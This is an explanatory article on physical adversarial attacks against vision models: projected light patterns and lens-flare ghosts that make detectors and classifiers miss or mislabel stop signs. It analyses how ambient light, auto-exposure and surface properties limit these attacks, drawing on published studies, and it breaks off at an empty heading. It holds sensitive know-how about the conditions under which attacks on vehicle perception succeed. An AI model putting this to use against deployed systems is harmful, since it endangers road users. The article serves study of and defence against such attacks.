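# How ambient light and background scenes affect adversarial perturbations in object recognition

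## What do illuminance, background and adversarial perturbation mean here?

Computer vision models label the things in a camera image. An adversarial perturbation is a deliberate change to an object's appearance that exploits a model's weaknesses to make it assign the wrong label or miss the object. The perturbation is physical when the attacker alters the object itself, for instance with a sticker or a beam of light, instead of editing the pixels of a digital image. The camera then records the altered object in the ambient light and against its background, and both can determine whether the attack works.

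In *SLAP*, Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2021) projected a computed pattern of coloured light onto a real stop sign on a private road and filmed it from an approaching car. Shortly before sunset, two object detectors missed the sign in more than 77% of the video frames. At noon, with the sun on the sign, the projection should fail because daylight would wash it out. This is an inference, since the brightest light in the experiments was an indoor setting far dimmer than sunshine, but the attack had already weakened sharply there against three of the four models.

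### Labels, boxes and what counts as success

An image classifier takes an image, gives each label on a fixed list a probability, and returns the most probable one. Traffic-sign classifiers usually receive a cutout of a sign that an earlier step has already located. An object detector must also locate the objects. It takes the whole frame and returns a set of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score, and the software discards boxes that score below a chosen threshold.

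An attack on a classifier succeeds when the classifier outputs the wrong label. An attack on a detector usually aims to make it miss an object, and what counts as a miss depends on the score threshold. Lovisotto and colleagues counted a stop sign as detected if any box labelled "stop sign" scored above 0.4 for the YOLOv3 detector or above 0.6 for Mask R-CNN, so a sign that was boxed only under another label counted as missed. A higher threshold would make the same pattern look more successful, because the detector would report fewer signs overall.

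Attacks also differ in which errors count as success. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) uses f for the model, x for the original image and δ for the perturbation. An untargeted attack needs f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), so any wrong label counts. A targeted attack needs f(x + δ) = t, where t is one label the attacker chose in advance. The stop-sign projection was untargeted because the optimisation lowered the score for "stop sign" without favouring any particular replacement. If the model classified the image correctly beforehand, every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so a 60% targeted success rate is a stronger result than a 60% untargeted rate on the same images.

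The attack success rate is the share of images in which the model makes the error the attacker wants. It means little without the baseline error, which is the share of images the model gets wrong with no attack, under the same light and in front of the same scene. This is easy to account for in digital experiments, because researchers can add the perturbation to images the model already classifies correctly. Physical experiments need separate footage of the unaltered object, because researchers can't film the same frame twice on a road.

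Lovisotto and colleagues filmed such footage and found that three of their four models recognised the plain sign well, while the fourth occasionally missed it. Google's Vision API, a commercial service they also tried, did much worse, failing to find most signs more than six metres away even without an attack. They therefore excluded frames beyond that distance from the comparison, since those errors would have been wrongly attributed to the projection.

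Their rates are also per frame. Neighbouring frames in a video look nearly alike, so several thousand frames amount to far fewer independent trials. A detector that misses a sign in 77% of frames still finds it in the other 23%, which may be enough for a vehicle that combines evidence over time.

### Perturbations made of light and perturbations made of ink

Physical attacks involve two steps between the attacker's design and the model's input that digital attacks skip. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, write the attacked image as x + R(M(δ), c). Here x is the original image, δ is the pattern as designed, and M is manufacture, which turns a file into ink or light. R is re-sampling, meaning capture by a camera, and c is the conditions at capture. They list illumination among the conditions that can weaken an attack, along with weather, blur,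 viewing angle and distance. The formula is simplified in that c affects only the pattern and x stays fixed, whereas in practice dusk changes how the whole sign and the street behind it look.

Physical perturbations are either light-based or printed, depending on what M produces. A light-based perturbation changes an object's appearance by adding, blocking or redirecting light. For example, a projector adds light, and an obstacle that casts a shadow blocks it. A printed perturbation is a pattern fixed to the object, such as a patch, sticker, camouflage coating or T-shirt design.

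A printed pattern reflects a share of whatever light falls on it, so it brightens and dims with the object around it. A projected pattern adds a limited amount of light, which other light on the object can wash out. Projection also restricts the range of colours. A sticker on a stop sign can be black or white, whereas Lovisotto and colleagues found that most projections onto the sign's red paint came out as some shade of red. However, a projector lets an attacker control timing by switching the light on for one vehicle and off for the next, while a sticker stays in place.

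### Illuminance, in lux

Illuminance is the amount of visible light falling on a surface per unit area. It is measured in lux, or lumens per square metre, where lumens measure the total visible light a source gives out. A thousand lumens spread evenly over one square metre produce 1,000 lux, and the same light spread over ten square metres produces 100 lux. How bright the surface looks also depends on how much of that light it reflects, so white paint looks brighter than black paint under the same lamp.

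The *Canada Occupational Health and Safety Regulations* set indoor light levels of 500 lux for ordinary desk work and 300 lux for conference rooms and reception areas, which are convenient reference points.

Illuminance at sunset is harder to specify. Lovisotto and colleagues cite roughly 400 lux for a clear sky and 40 lux for an overcast one, and they measured about 120 lux at the sign shortly before sunset. The light changes quickly at that hour. In *Mesopic Illumination in Natural Environments*, Pereyra, Lanca and colleagues (2026) took lux meter readings on clear evenings in and around Buenos Aires and found that illuminance fell from 40 lux to 0.1 lux, which is near darkness, in only 25 to 30 minutes.

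Published illuminance values for an overcast day differ by more than a factor of ten. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides *Radio- and photometric quantities* give 8,000 to 20,000 lux. Advanced Buildings' design guide *LUX* gives 1,000 to 30,000 lux for North America, depending on the hour, season and place, and this wider range is safer to use.

The usual figure for full sun is 100,000 lux, which Spitschan, Aguirre and colleagues (2016) give as an upper level in *Variation of outdoor illumination as a function of solar elevation*. A road sign stands upright and seldom faces the sun directly, so research on sunglasses offers a better guide. In *Improving filter recommendations*, Marié, Moger and Brasselet (2026) recorded the light on an upright sensor at the front of a spectacle frame, in Paris on summer days between noon and 4 p.m. Their medians include some overcast visits.

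| Condition | Illuminance (lux) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset, overcast sky | about 40 | Lovisotto and colleagues |
| Tree shade, summer afternoon, upright sensor | 370 (median) | Marié and colleagues |
| Sunset, clear sky | about 400 | Lovisotto and colleagues |
| Desk work in an office | 500 | Government of Canada |
| Overcast day | 1,000–30,000 | Advanced Buildings |
| Summer afternoon, upright sensor facing away from the sun | 10,700 (median) | Marié and colleagues |
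| Summer afternoon, upright sensor facing the sun | 47,700 (median), 90,200 (peak) | Marié and colleagues |
| Direct sunlight, upper level | 100,000 | Spitschan and colleagues |

Time of day is a poor substitute for a light reading taken at the object, because a sign under trees on a bright afternoon may receive no more light than one in the open at sunset. In *Ambient light level varies with different locations and environmental conditions*, Bhandary, Dhakal and colleagues (2021) found an even wider spread in Hyderabad. With the sensor uncovered, readings in one open playground ranged from 1,120 to 93,500 lux across different hours, weather and sensor directions, while daytime readings in a space enclosed by four buildings never exceeded 102 lux.

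The light ratio is the attacker's illuminance on the object divided by the ambient illuminance. The stop-sign projector could put roughly 800 lux of white light on the sign, which gives a ratio of nearly 7 in the 120 lux of the road test. The ratio would be below 0.02 at the Paris median for a surface facing the sun. The operational envelope is the set of viewing conditions, including light, distance and angle, under which a fixed attack succeeds. It depends on the model under attack.

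### What the camera does to the light

Cameras do not record illuminance directly, because auto-exposure adjusts the exposure time and the gain (the amplification of the sensor's signal) to keep the image at a usable brightness. In the stop-sign experiments, the camera used to measure the projected colours chose an exposure of 33 milliseconds at 120 lux and 9 milliseconds at 600 lux. This cut the exposure time by a factor of about 3.7 for a fivefold increase in light, so much of the difference in brightness disappeared from the image. The shorter exposure also captured less of the projector's light. In dim conditions, higher gain adds random pixel noise, and Lovisotto and colleagues had to take the median of ten frames to remove it from their colour measurements.

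White balance makes a similar correction for colour, rescaling the camera's red, green and blue channels so that a white surface stays roughly white when the colour of the light changes. The colour of daylight changes a good deal, and Spitschan and colleagues measured it turning steadily bluer as the sun sank through early twilight. The camera therefore corrects for both the brightness and the tint of the light before a pattern that depends on exact colours reaches the model, and two cameras may correct differently.

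### Three things called "background"

Papers on physical attacks use "background" to mean the light around an object, the scenery behind it or the surface under the pattern. *SLAP* uses it in two of these ways. Its "background color" is the colour of the material that receives the projection, while its "road backgrounds" are pictures of streets into which the software pastes a stop sign to compute the pattern. A claim that an attack "works on any background" could therefore mean that it works on any surface, in front of any scenery or in bright surroundings.

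Ambient light is all light that falls on the object from sources the attacker does not control, such as the sun, sky, street lamps and headlights. Its illuminance is measured in lux. The background scene is what the camera records behind and around the target object, such as a hedge, a brick wall or the post that carries the sign. The target surface is the part of the object on which the attacker projects or prints the pattern. Its colour and reflectivity limit what a projection can do. On a stop sign, for instance, the white lettering can take on blue tones that the red paint cannot.

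The ambient light, the background scene and the target surface can each change while the other two stay the same. Moving the sign from a hedge to a brick wall changes the background scene, and repainting it changes the target surface. A passing cloud changes the ambient light on the sign, though it usually darkens the background too. Auto-exposure also links them. If a bright sky fills most of the frame, the camera shortens its exposure and the sign comes out darker in the image, even though the illuminance on the sign has not changed.

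The background scene also affects the two kinds of model differently. A classifier that receives a tight cutout gets little of the scene, while a detector processes all of it and may use it as evidence. Earlier work on attacks against detectors had found that the post under a stop sign helps a detector recognise the sign, so Lovisotto and colleagues included a post in their simulated images. They varied the road scene and the sign's size, angle and brightness, and optimised the pattern for its average effect over all the images, a procedure known as expectation over transformation (EOT). EOT prepares a pattern only for the kinds of variation that the designer simulated.

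## Why does ambient light weaken a perturbation made of light?

The camera records only the total of the projected and ambient light that a surface reflects. As the ambient share grows, the bright and dark parts of the projected pattern look more alike in the image. We can predict how quickly this happens from basic optics, which also helps explain why some objects resist projected attacks even in a dim room.

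### From light on a surface to a pixel value

A small patch of the target surface receives illuminance A from ambient light and illuminance L from the attacker's projector. Light from separate sources adds up, so the total is A + L. *SPAA* (2020), a study of inconspicuous projected patterns, defines the attack as adding the projector's light to the existing lighting while the shapes and materials in the scene stay the same.

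The patch reflects a fraction ρ of the light, which is its reflectance. The camera gathers the reflected light for an exposure time t and amplifies the signal by a gain k, which here also absorbs fixed properties of the lens. The recorded brightness p is therefore

p = k × t × ρ × (A + L)

The camera then converts p into a pixel value, usually a whole number from 0 to 255 in each colour channel. It records anything above the maximum as 255, which is called saturation. It also applies gamma correction, which raises the brightness to a power of about 1/2.2 and so gives dark tones a larger share of the available values. To simulate projected attacks, *VIPA* (Han, Deng and Huang, 2026) likewise adds ambient light to the reflected projector light, applies gamma correction and cuts off values outside the permitted range.

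Now compare two neighbouring patches of the same paint, one under a bright part of the pattern and one that the pattern leaves dark. The first receives A + L and the second only A. Dividing one brightness by the other gives

(A + L) / A = 1 + L/A

Exposure time, gain and reflectance cancel, leaving only the light ratio, L/A. If the ambient light doubles and the projector's light stays the same, the ratio halves.

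### What auto-exposure does and does not change

Auto-exposure might seem to help the attacker, because it keeps the image at a usable brightness as the surroundings get brighter. But it scales the lit and unlit patches by the same factor. Suppose the camera holds the brightness of the scene steady by keeping k × t × A equal to a constant c. Replacing k × t with c/A in the formula gives

p = c × ρ × (1 + L/A)

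The attacker's contribution to the image is c × ρ × L/A, so it depends on the ratio of projector light (L) to ambient light (A) rather than on the absolute amount of either. A sign under 120 lux of ambient light and 800 lux of projector light would look the same in the image as one under 1,200 lux and 8,000 lux. If the projector light stays constant, the attacker's contribution shrinks in inverse proportion to the ambient light.

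Real cameras come fairly close to this behaviour. For the camera that Lovisotto and colleagues used to measure projected colours, illuminance multiplied by exposure time is about 5,300 to 5,400 at 300, 440 and 600 lux, 4,500 at 180 lux and 4,000 at 120 lux. The camera may have made up the shortfall in dim light with extra gain. It also needed several frames to settle after each change of projected colour, so the formula applies once the camera has adjusted.

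If the light ratio is what matters, a pattern computed in one place should also work in another with the same ambient light. The road test of the stop-sign projection supports this. Lovisotto and colleagues reused the patterns they had computed in a lecture theatre at the same 120 lux, and the results on the road closely matched those indoors.

The light's shrinking contribution also affected the optimisation, before anyone filmed an attack. The optimisation minimised a loss that combined the model's "stop sign" score with penalties on the pattern, so a high final loss meant it had found no good pattern. For one traffic-sign classifier, Gtsrb-CNN, the final loss rose from 0.01 at 120 lux to 9.12 at 600 lux, and for the YOLOv3 detector it rose from 0.09 to 1.80. Brighter surroundings left fewer colours to work with, and the attack success rate also fell.

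### A worked example with 800 lux

The table applies the formula to a white surface lit by 800 lux of white light from the stop-sign projector, assuming the brightest part of the pattern just reaches a pixel value of 255. The 18,000 lux row uses Lovisotto and colleagues' figure for a sunny day, and the last row uses the Paris median for an upright surface facing the sun.

| Ambient light (lux) | Lit part compared with unlit part | Pixel value of lit part | Pixel value of unlit part | Difference |
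|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 7.7 times as bright | 255 | 101 | 154 |
| 300 | 3.7 times | 255 | 141 | 114 |
| 600 | 2.3 times | 255 | 173 | 82 |
| 18,000 | 1.04 times | 255 | 250 | 5 |
| 47,700 | 1.02 times | 255 | 253 | 2 |

For example, at 600 lux of ambient light, the lit part receives 1,400 lux, so the unlit part is 600/1,400, or 43%, as bright. Gamma correction turns 0.43 into 0.68, which is a pixel value of about 173 out of 255.

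At 120 lux of ambient light, the attacker can choose among some 154 levels of brightness, but on a sunny day there are only about five. To get the same contrast at 18,000 lux as at 120 lux, the attacker would have to project 120,000 lux onto the sign, which is more than direct sunlight supplies.

The calculation assumes a matte white surface in even light, a projector that emits nothing where the pattern is black, and a camera that applies one exposure and one gamma curve to the whole frame. Most departures from these assumptions hurt the attacker. Real projectors emit some light where the pattern is black, and a coloured pattern delivers less than 800 lux because that figure is for white light. A darker exposure also shrinks the differences in pixel value. If the lit part comes out at 128 instead of 255, the five-level difference on a sunny day falls to two or three. The effect of cameras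 that brighten shadows separately from highlights is harder to predict, and could either strengthen or weaken the pattern.

### OPAD's model of projector and camera

The formula so far treats light as a single quantity, whereas projectors and cameras both work with red, green and blue, and coloured paint reflects the three unequally. Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan (2021), in *Optical Adversarial Attack*, a method they abbreviate as OPAD, give a model that includes colour. At each pixel,

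g = V·M(f) + b

Here g is the colour that the camera records, as three numbers for red, green and blue. The other terms are:

- f is the colour that the computer sends to the projector, as three numbers between 0 and 1.
- M is the projector's response, which converts each of those numbers into an actual brightness. The response is a curve, so sending twice the number does not produce twice the light. It belongs to the projector and stays the same whatever the target.
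- V is a 3 × 3 matrix that converts projected colour into recorded colour. One of its nine entries, for instance, gives the amount by which projected green light raises the camera's red reading. V depends on the surface, so it differs between the red paint and the white lettering of a stop sign.
- b is the colour that the background illumination produces without the projector.

V·M(f) corresponds to k × t × ρ × L in the earlier formula, and b corresponds to k × t × ρ × A. When the ambient light rises and the camera shortens its exposure, b stays roughly constant while every entry of V shrinks. Gnanasambandam and colleagues estimate the model from six photographs of each scene, so each estimate holds for one object under one lighting condition and would be out of date if the weather changed.

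Lovisotto and colleagues handled the same problem without an explicit formula. They projected 27 colours onto the sign and trained a small neural network to predict the recorded colour from the surface colour and the projected colour. Their network is simpler to fit, but the terms of OPAD's model have a physical meaning, so the model can be used to work out in advance which colours projection cannot produce on the surface.

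### The feasible set of colours

OPAD begins by lighting the object with a uniform grey, f₀, and then adds a pattern δ to it. The projector can therefore darken a spot relative to the grey, by sending less light there, as well as brighten it. The change that the camera records is

η = V·M(f₀ + δ) − V·M(f₀)

and the sum f₀ + δ must stay between 0 and 1, because the projector cannot emit less than no light or more than its maximum. The set of all changes η that satisfy this condition is the feasible set, which Gnanasambandam and colleagues write as Ω.

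At each pixel, the colours that the computer can send form a cube with red, green and blue as its three sides. M changes the lengths of the sides to make a rectangular box, and V then tilts, skews and shrinks the box into the shape of the feasible set. If this shape is large, the attacker can push the pixel a long way in any colour direction, but if it is flat, some colour changes are impossible at any projector setting.

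The ambient term b drops out of the formula for η because it is the same with and without the pattern. Ambient light still shrinks the feasible set through V. If exposure time were the only thing that changed between 120 and 600 lux in the stop-sign experiments, every side of the box would shrink by a factor of 3.7 and its volume would fall to about one fiftieth.

To succeed, an attack needs a feasible change that also fools the model. Gnanasambandam and colleagues analyse this for a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results and picks one of two labels according to the sign of the total, so the boundary between the labels is flat. The attack succeeds if some change within Ω moves the image across the boundary while staying below a chosen limit, α, on visible alteration. They describe this as a theoretical guarantee about which objects an attacker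 can and cannot affect. That claim is too strong for the neural networks they attack, whose boundaries are curved and have no simple formula, but the analysis is still useful for identifying surfaces that allow an attacker only a small range of changes.

To stay within the feasible set, OPAD converts the desired image into projector colours after each optimisation step, clips them to the permitted range and converts them back into an image. When Gnanasambandam and colleagues skipped this procedure in an attack on a cardigan, the optimisation produced colours that the projector could not create. They also avoided the extremes of the projector's range, where small errors in the model grow large, which shrinks the usable set further.

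### Surfaces and pixels that resist added light

A projector can only add light, so it cannot make any part of an object darker than ambient light alone would. OPAD can darken areas by dimming its grey baseline, but only to that limit, which is a pixel value of 101 in the 120 lux example and 250 on a sunny day. A black sticker can make the surface darker than that because it absorbs the ambient light.

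Once a pixel's colour channel reaches 255, it is saturated, and more light in that channel doesn't change its value. Gnanasambandam and colleagues give a bright red shirt as an example of a difficult target because its red value is already very high, and they suggest deliberately keeping pixels near saturation as a protection.

Projected light changes a dark surface by fewer pixel values than a light one, because the dark surface reflects less of it. The ratio of lit to unlit brightness doesn't depend on reflectance, so a black patch under the projector still becomes 7.7 times as bright at 120 lux. Suppose that white paint reflects 90% of the light, black paint reflects 5%, and the exposure gives lit white paint a pixel value of 255. At 120 lux, lit black paint then comes out near 69 and unlit black paint near 27, a difference of 42 levels compared with 154 on white. At 18,000 lux the difference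 on black is about one level. Han and colleagues had this problem with a basketball whose dark brown and black regions absorbed much of the projected light, which made their computer model of the ball inaccurate.

Glossy surfaces send most of the projected light off in one direction and scatter little of it towards the camera. Gnanasambandam and colleagues list reflective objects such as apples among those with a nearly singular V, meaning that different projected colours produce almost the same recorded colour. Fabrics and rough surfaces respond much better. Lovisotto and colleagues, however, consider traffic signs easy targets because their material is highly reflective. The two observations are compatible if "reflective" means glossy in the first case and efficient at returning light to the camera in the second. A shiny highlight is not enough for the attacker, who needs the added light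 to reach the camera from the whole patterned area.

Sensor noise sets a lower limit on useful differences, because a difference of one or two levels can disappear in the fluctuations from frame to frame. Relative to the signal, both the noise and the pattern are strongest in dim light and weaker in sunshine.

Small differences can still fool a classifier, though. In the examples that Gnanasambandam and colleagues list, the recorded image differed from the image under plain grey light by an average of only 2 to 7 levels out of 255. Han and colleagues report similarly faint changes, with untargeted success in 75% of tests and targeted success in 32%, averaged over five scenes, three classifiers and camera positions not used in the optimisation. An attack may therefore still be possible on a sunny day, when only five levels are available. However, both groups had calibrated their patterns to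 the scene, and an average can hide larger changes in parts of the image. The OPAD patterns could also use a projector's full range in favourable light, whereas in sunshine five levels would be the maximum anywhere on the object.

### What OPAD's tests found

Gnanasambandam and colleagues tested their model on a teddy bear, a cardigan, a basketball and a mug. They attacked each object 16 times, once for each combination of four target labels, two classifiers (VGG-16 and ResNet-50) and two ways of measuring the size of the perturbation. All the attacks used full knowledge of the classifier.

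| Target label | Cardigan | Basketball | Mug | Teddy bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poncho | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wool | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Buckler (a small shield) | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Whiskey jug | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Total | 16 of 16 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 16 | 3 of 16 |

Of the 64 attacks, 31 succeeded. Success depended little on the classifier (17 of 32 against VGG-16 and 14 of 32 against ResNet-50) or on how the perturbation was measured (16 and 15 successes). The object mattered far more, which Gnanasambandam and colleagues attribute to the feasible set, Ω. The cardigan's fabric scatters projected light well in all three colours, so its Ω is large. The mug and the teddy bear respond poorly to projected light, so it often could not produce the colours the attack needed.

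This explanation fits the cardigan well, but the individual results suggest that the target label's resemblance to the real object also matters. All three successes with the teddy bear had the target label "wool", and three of the four with the mug had "whiskey jug", both of which resemble the real object in texture or shape. The teddy bear's feasible set does not depend on the target label, so it cannot explain on its own why "wool" succeeded three times and the other labels never did. Han and colleagues similarly found that none of the methods they compared could get a teddy bear classified as sunscreen, which they attributed to the large visual difference between the two categories. OPAD's geometry allows for both explanations, since an attack needs a large enough feasible set and a close enough decision boundary.

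A second experiment tested whether modelling the surface point by point improved the attack. Gnanasambandam and colleagues tried to get a book classified as each of 15 randomly chosen categories, such as an alligator or a microphone. OPAD succeeded for 10 of them. An earlier method, which applied a single colour correction to the whole scene, succeeded for 3, all among OPAD's 10. The test was small, with one object and 15 attempts, but the gap supports the idea that V must vary across the surface. The necessary strength also depended on the target, with a comic book requiring a weaker pattern than a pretzel. Both patterns remained visible to people.

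The last test varied the camera's gain, which cancels out in the formula. The researchers computed an attack on a metal stop sign with the camera at ISO 800, where ISO is the setting that controls gain, and then photographed the sign at other settings. The attack worked at ISO 200, 400, 800 and 1600 and failed at ISO 3200, as the formula predicts. Changing the gain scales the lit and unlit parts together and leaves their ratio unchanged until the brightest pixels saturate and the pattern loses its upper range. Gnanasambandam and colleagues report that many pixels had saturated at ISO 3200.

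### Light aimed at the camera

An attacker can also shine light into the camera instead of onto the object. A strong light makes the camera shorten its exposure, as a bright sky does, so the rest of the picture comes out darker.

Man, Li and Gerdes (2020) combined this effect with lens flare in *GhostImage*. When a bright source shines into a lens, a little of the light bounces between the glass elements and forms faint coloured shapes, called ghosts, elsewhere in the image. They used a projector as the source, so that the ghost carried a pattern, and lined it up with a traffic sign in the image without projecting the pattern onto the sign itself.

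To measure the effect on exposure, they fixed a piece of white paper to a blackboard, away from the ghost, and recorded how its pixel values fell as the projector grew brighter. They describe the result with a dimming ratio,

γ = E / (I + E)

where E is the ambient illuminance and I is the projector's illuminance at the camera. With their indoor example values of 300 lux of ambient light and 400 lux from the projector, γ is 300/700, so the paper falls to 43% of its original pixel value. At the projector's maximum of 1,200 lux it falls to 20%. In daylight of 40,000 lux, the same 1,200 lux would leave it at 97%.

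In Man and colleagues' model, γ multiplies both the ghost and the sign, so auto-exposure again leaves the ratio between them unchanged. Auto-exposure helps the attacker by preventing saturation. At a fixed exposure, a bright ghost added to a well-lit sign could exceed the camera's range and appear plain white. When auto-exposure shortens the exposure, the ghost keeps its colours while the sign fades towards black. The ghost can still only add light, so they penalised negative values during optimisation to keep the pattern physically possible.

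The outdoor tests used a camera on the bonnet of a car near a stop sign, with the projector about four metres away. The attacks were targeted, and the classifier could distinguish eight kinds of sign.

| Time | Ambient light (lux) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Noon | 40,000 | 0% |
| Dusk | 4,000 | 51% |
| Night, headlights on | 30 | 42.9% |

The light ratio predicts the failure at noon, but not the difference between dusk and night. The attack did slightly worse at night, even though the ambient light was more than a hundred times weaker. Man and colleagues note that both success rates were about 30% lower than in the laboratory, partly because they had not recalibrated their model for the road.

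Auto-exposure may have contributed little to the successes at dusk. The projector's maximum of 1,200 lux applies at one metre, and would fall to about 75 lux at four metres if the light spread out evenly. By Man and colleagues' formula, 75 lux would dim a 4,000 lux scene by only 2%. If the projector was no stronger outdoors, the ghosts themselves must have caused most of the successes. A test with a second camera, on which the researchers could not switch on auto-exposure, also suggests this. Attacks that added a non-existent sign still succeeded 75% of the time at one metre, compared with 100% for the first camera. The second camera also had a simpler lens and showed coarser ghosts, so the difference cannot be attributed to exposure alone.

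Ambient light also limits a newer attack on the camera's exposure system. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (Domeke, Kühr and colleagues, 2026) used pulsed light to disrupt cameras that merge several exposures into one image. In simulations, the strongest source darkened the output by 80% at night but changed it by less than 4% during the day.

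## How fast do projected attacks fail as the surroundings get brighter?

Projected attacks can work almost every time in dim light but mostly fail when the surroundings get moderately brighter. The stop-sign experiments of Lovisotto and colleagues give the most detailed measurements. One detector missed the attacked sign in 91% of video frames at 180 lux but in only 14% at 300 lux, while another model was still wrong in more than half of the frames at 600 lux. The light level at which an attack fails depends heavily on the model, and other experiments show that it also depends on the object, the projector and how researchers count success.

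### Five light levels and four models

Lovisotto and colleagues placed a real stop sign, 60 centimetres across, in a lecture theatre and varied the light falling on it. Slightly dimmed ceiling lights gave 120 lux, and the room's normal lighting gave 180 lux. For 300, 440 and 600 lux, they added a floodlight and moved it progressively closer to the sign. They attacked two detectors, YOLOv3 and Mask-RCNN, and two traffic-sign classifiers, Gtsrb-CNN and Lisa-CNN, named after the sign-image datasets they were trained on.

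At each light level, the researchers repeated their colour measurements and computed a new pattern for each model. They then filmed the sign from 1 to 12 metres away and from up to 30 degrees to either side, collecting at least 3,438 frames for each pattern. The attack succeeded in a frame if the model did not report a stop sign.

This procedure favours the attacker, who knows the model completely and has a pattern made for the exact light level. A pattern computed at dusk and left running as the surroundings brightened would probably fail sooner. The light ratios in the table assume the projector's 800 lux of white light.

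| Ambient light (lux) | Light ratio | YOLOv3 | Mask-RCNN | Gtsrb-CNN | Lisa-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 6.7 | 100.0% | 97.1% | 99.96% or 99.9% | 100.00% or 100.0% |
| 180 | 4.4 | 99.9% | 91.0% | 90.53% or 85.7% | 99.95% or 100.0% |
| 300 | 2.7 | 96.5% | 14.0% | 56.51% or 48.0% | 99.81% or 100.0% |
| 440 | 1.8 | 49.5% | 3.3% | 56.34% or 43.7% | 98.44% or 97.4% |
| 600 | 1.3 | 17.8% | 0.4% | 12.79% or 7.2% | 69.05% or 57.5% |

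Each classifier has two figures because the paper reports the results in two tables, one on defences and one on transfer between models, and the tables differ. The gap between them is negligible in dim light but reaches about 12 percentage points at 440 lux for Gtsrb-CNN and at 600 lux for Lisa-CNN. Both tables show the same overall decline, but the classifiers' rates in brighter light are only approximate.

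### Why the models fail at different light levels

Brighter surroundings weaken the projected pattern gradually, but in each frame the attack either succeeds or fails. Suppose a projection lowers YOLOv3's score for the stop sign to 0.1. If more ambient light raises the score to 0.3, the detector still misses the sign because the threshold is 0.4. A little more light raises the score past the threshold, and the attack fails in that frame. In dim light, the score in most frames is far enough below the threshold that a little more light barely changes the success rate. The rate then drops quickly as the scores in many frames cross the threshold at similar light levels. The drop is spread over a range of light levels because the frames differ in distance and angle.

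The size of the margin depends on which visual features the model uses. Lovisotto and colleagues found that Mask-RCNN sometimes recognised a stop sign from its octagonal outline alone, or from a faint reflection of the sign in a window. A projection can change the colours inside the outline but not the sign's physical edge. Even at 120 lux, Mask-RCNN partly resisted the attack at short distances, where the outline is largest in the image.

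The researchers suggest that Mask-RCNN may have learned more robust features because it is a more complex model, and that its two-stage design may help. The model first proposes regions that might contain an object and then examines each one, which takes about 300 milliseconds per image, compared with 22 for YOLOv3's single pass. Mask-RCNN also had the higher score threshold, 0.6, which should have made the attack look more successful against it, so the thresholds do not explain the difference.

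The classifiers received only a cutout of the sign, reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, so they had less information than a detector that processes the whole scene. That may have made them easier to fool. Their training must also have mattered, because Lisa-CNN was much weaker than Gtsrb-CNN even though both received cutouts of the same size.

At 600 lux, the simulated attack also worked much better against YOLOv3 than the real one. The final loss was 1.80, summed over a batch of 20 simulated images. Any image in which YOLOv3 found the sign must have added at least 0.4 to this total, so it could have found the sign in at most four of the 20. In the real footage, it found the sign in 82% of frames. The simulation and the footage were still consistent at 300 lux but diverged at 440 lux. One possible reason is that small errors in predicting the projected colours matter more when the attacker has only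 a narrow range of colours left.

### Patterns made for one model and tried on another

An attacker without access to the model in the target vehicle would have to compute the pattern on a different model and hope that it also works on the target. Lovisotto and colleagues tested this by running the footage of each pattern through all the other models, including Google's Vision API, whose internal workings they could not inspect.

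| Ambient light (lux) | Mask-RCNN pattern tested on YOLOv3 | YOLOv3 pattern tested on Mask-RCNN | YOLOv3 pattern tested on Google Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 98.7% | 73.4% | 100.0% |
| 180 | 96.3% | 4.0% | 90.6% |
| 300 | 32.0% | 3.6% | 72.3% |
| 440 | 5.4% | 0.8% | 35.3% |
| 600 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 23.7% |

Patterns transferred between the two detectors failed at lower light levels than patterns used on the detector they were made for. At 300 lux, YOLOv3 missed the sign in 96.5% of frames under the pattern made for it, but in only 32.0% under the pattern made for Mask-RCNN. A transferred pattern usually fits the new model less well, so a smaller increase in light is enough to make it fail.

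Patterns also transferred better from Mask-RCNN to YOLOv3 than in the other direction. At 300 lux, the Mask-RCNN pattern fooled YOLOv3 more than twice as often as it fooled Mask-RCNN itself. The researchers conclude that computing a pattern on a more complex model helps the attacker. A simpler explanation that also fits the result is that YOLOv3 is easier to fool with any pattern.

At 120 lux, the patterns made for YOLOv3 and Mask-RCNN never fooled Gtsrb-CNN. At 440 lux, new patterns for the same two detectors appeared to fool it in 40.3% and 41.1% of frames, almost as often as the pattern made for Gtsrb-CNN itself (43.7%). Projections are unlikely to have become more effective as brighter light washed them out, so the floodlight or the classifier's own weaknesses may have caused many of these errors. If so, the attack itself caused errors in far fewer than 43.7% of frames at 440 lux, and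 the apparent plateau in its success rate against Gtsrb-CNN between 300 and 440 lux comes from a rising baseline error. The published indoor baseline covers only 180 lux, so we can't check this directly.

The same problem may affect the Google results. At 440 lux, the API missed the sign in 27% to 35% of the frames tested for each of the four patterns.

The researchers also trained new copies of the two classifiers from scratch, using ordinary training with no defence. None of the patterns fooled these copies in a measurable share of frames at any of the five light levels. The bright footage therefore still contained enough information to recognise the sign, and the original classifiers were unusually fragile. These results also show that a pattern can fail against a second copy of the design it was made for, even at 120 lux.

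### What the road test adds

The outdoor test, at about 120 lux, added a moving camera, natural light and greater distances. A car with its headlights on approached the sign at 10 to 15 kilometres per hour, and the footage runs from 18 metres away to about 7 metres, where the sign left the picture. Both classifiers failed in every frame. The detectors missed the sign in just over 77% of frames, compared with 100% for YOLOv3 and 97.1% for Mask-RCNN indoors at the same light level. Lovisotto and colleagues describe the outdoor results as close to the indoor ones, which is fair for the classifiers, but the detectors found the sign noticeably more often on the road than in the lecture theatre.

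The indoor patterns had been computed at the same illuminance, so the test does not show whether a pattern would still work at a different one. The car's headlights made no noticeable difference, although the researchers expect high beams to weaken the projection.

They also drove past the sign at 190, 280 and 450 lux, so the outdoor tests, like the indoor ones, were all in light much dimmer than daylight. The researchers date the 120 lux footage to about 5:40 p.m., about 40 minutes before sunset on a clear day. A sign in the open should have received more than 400 lux then, so this one was probably in shade.

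### A model car under three light levels

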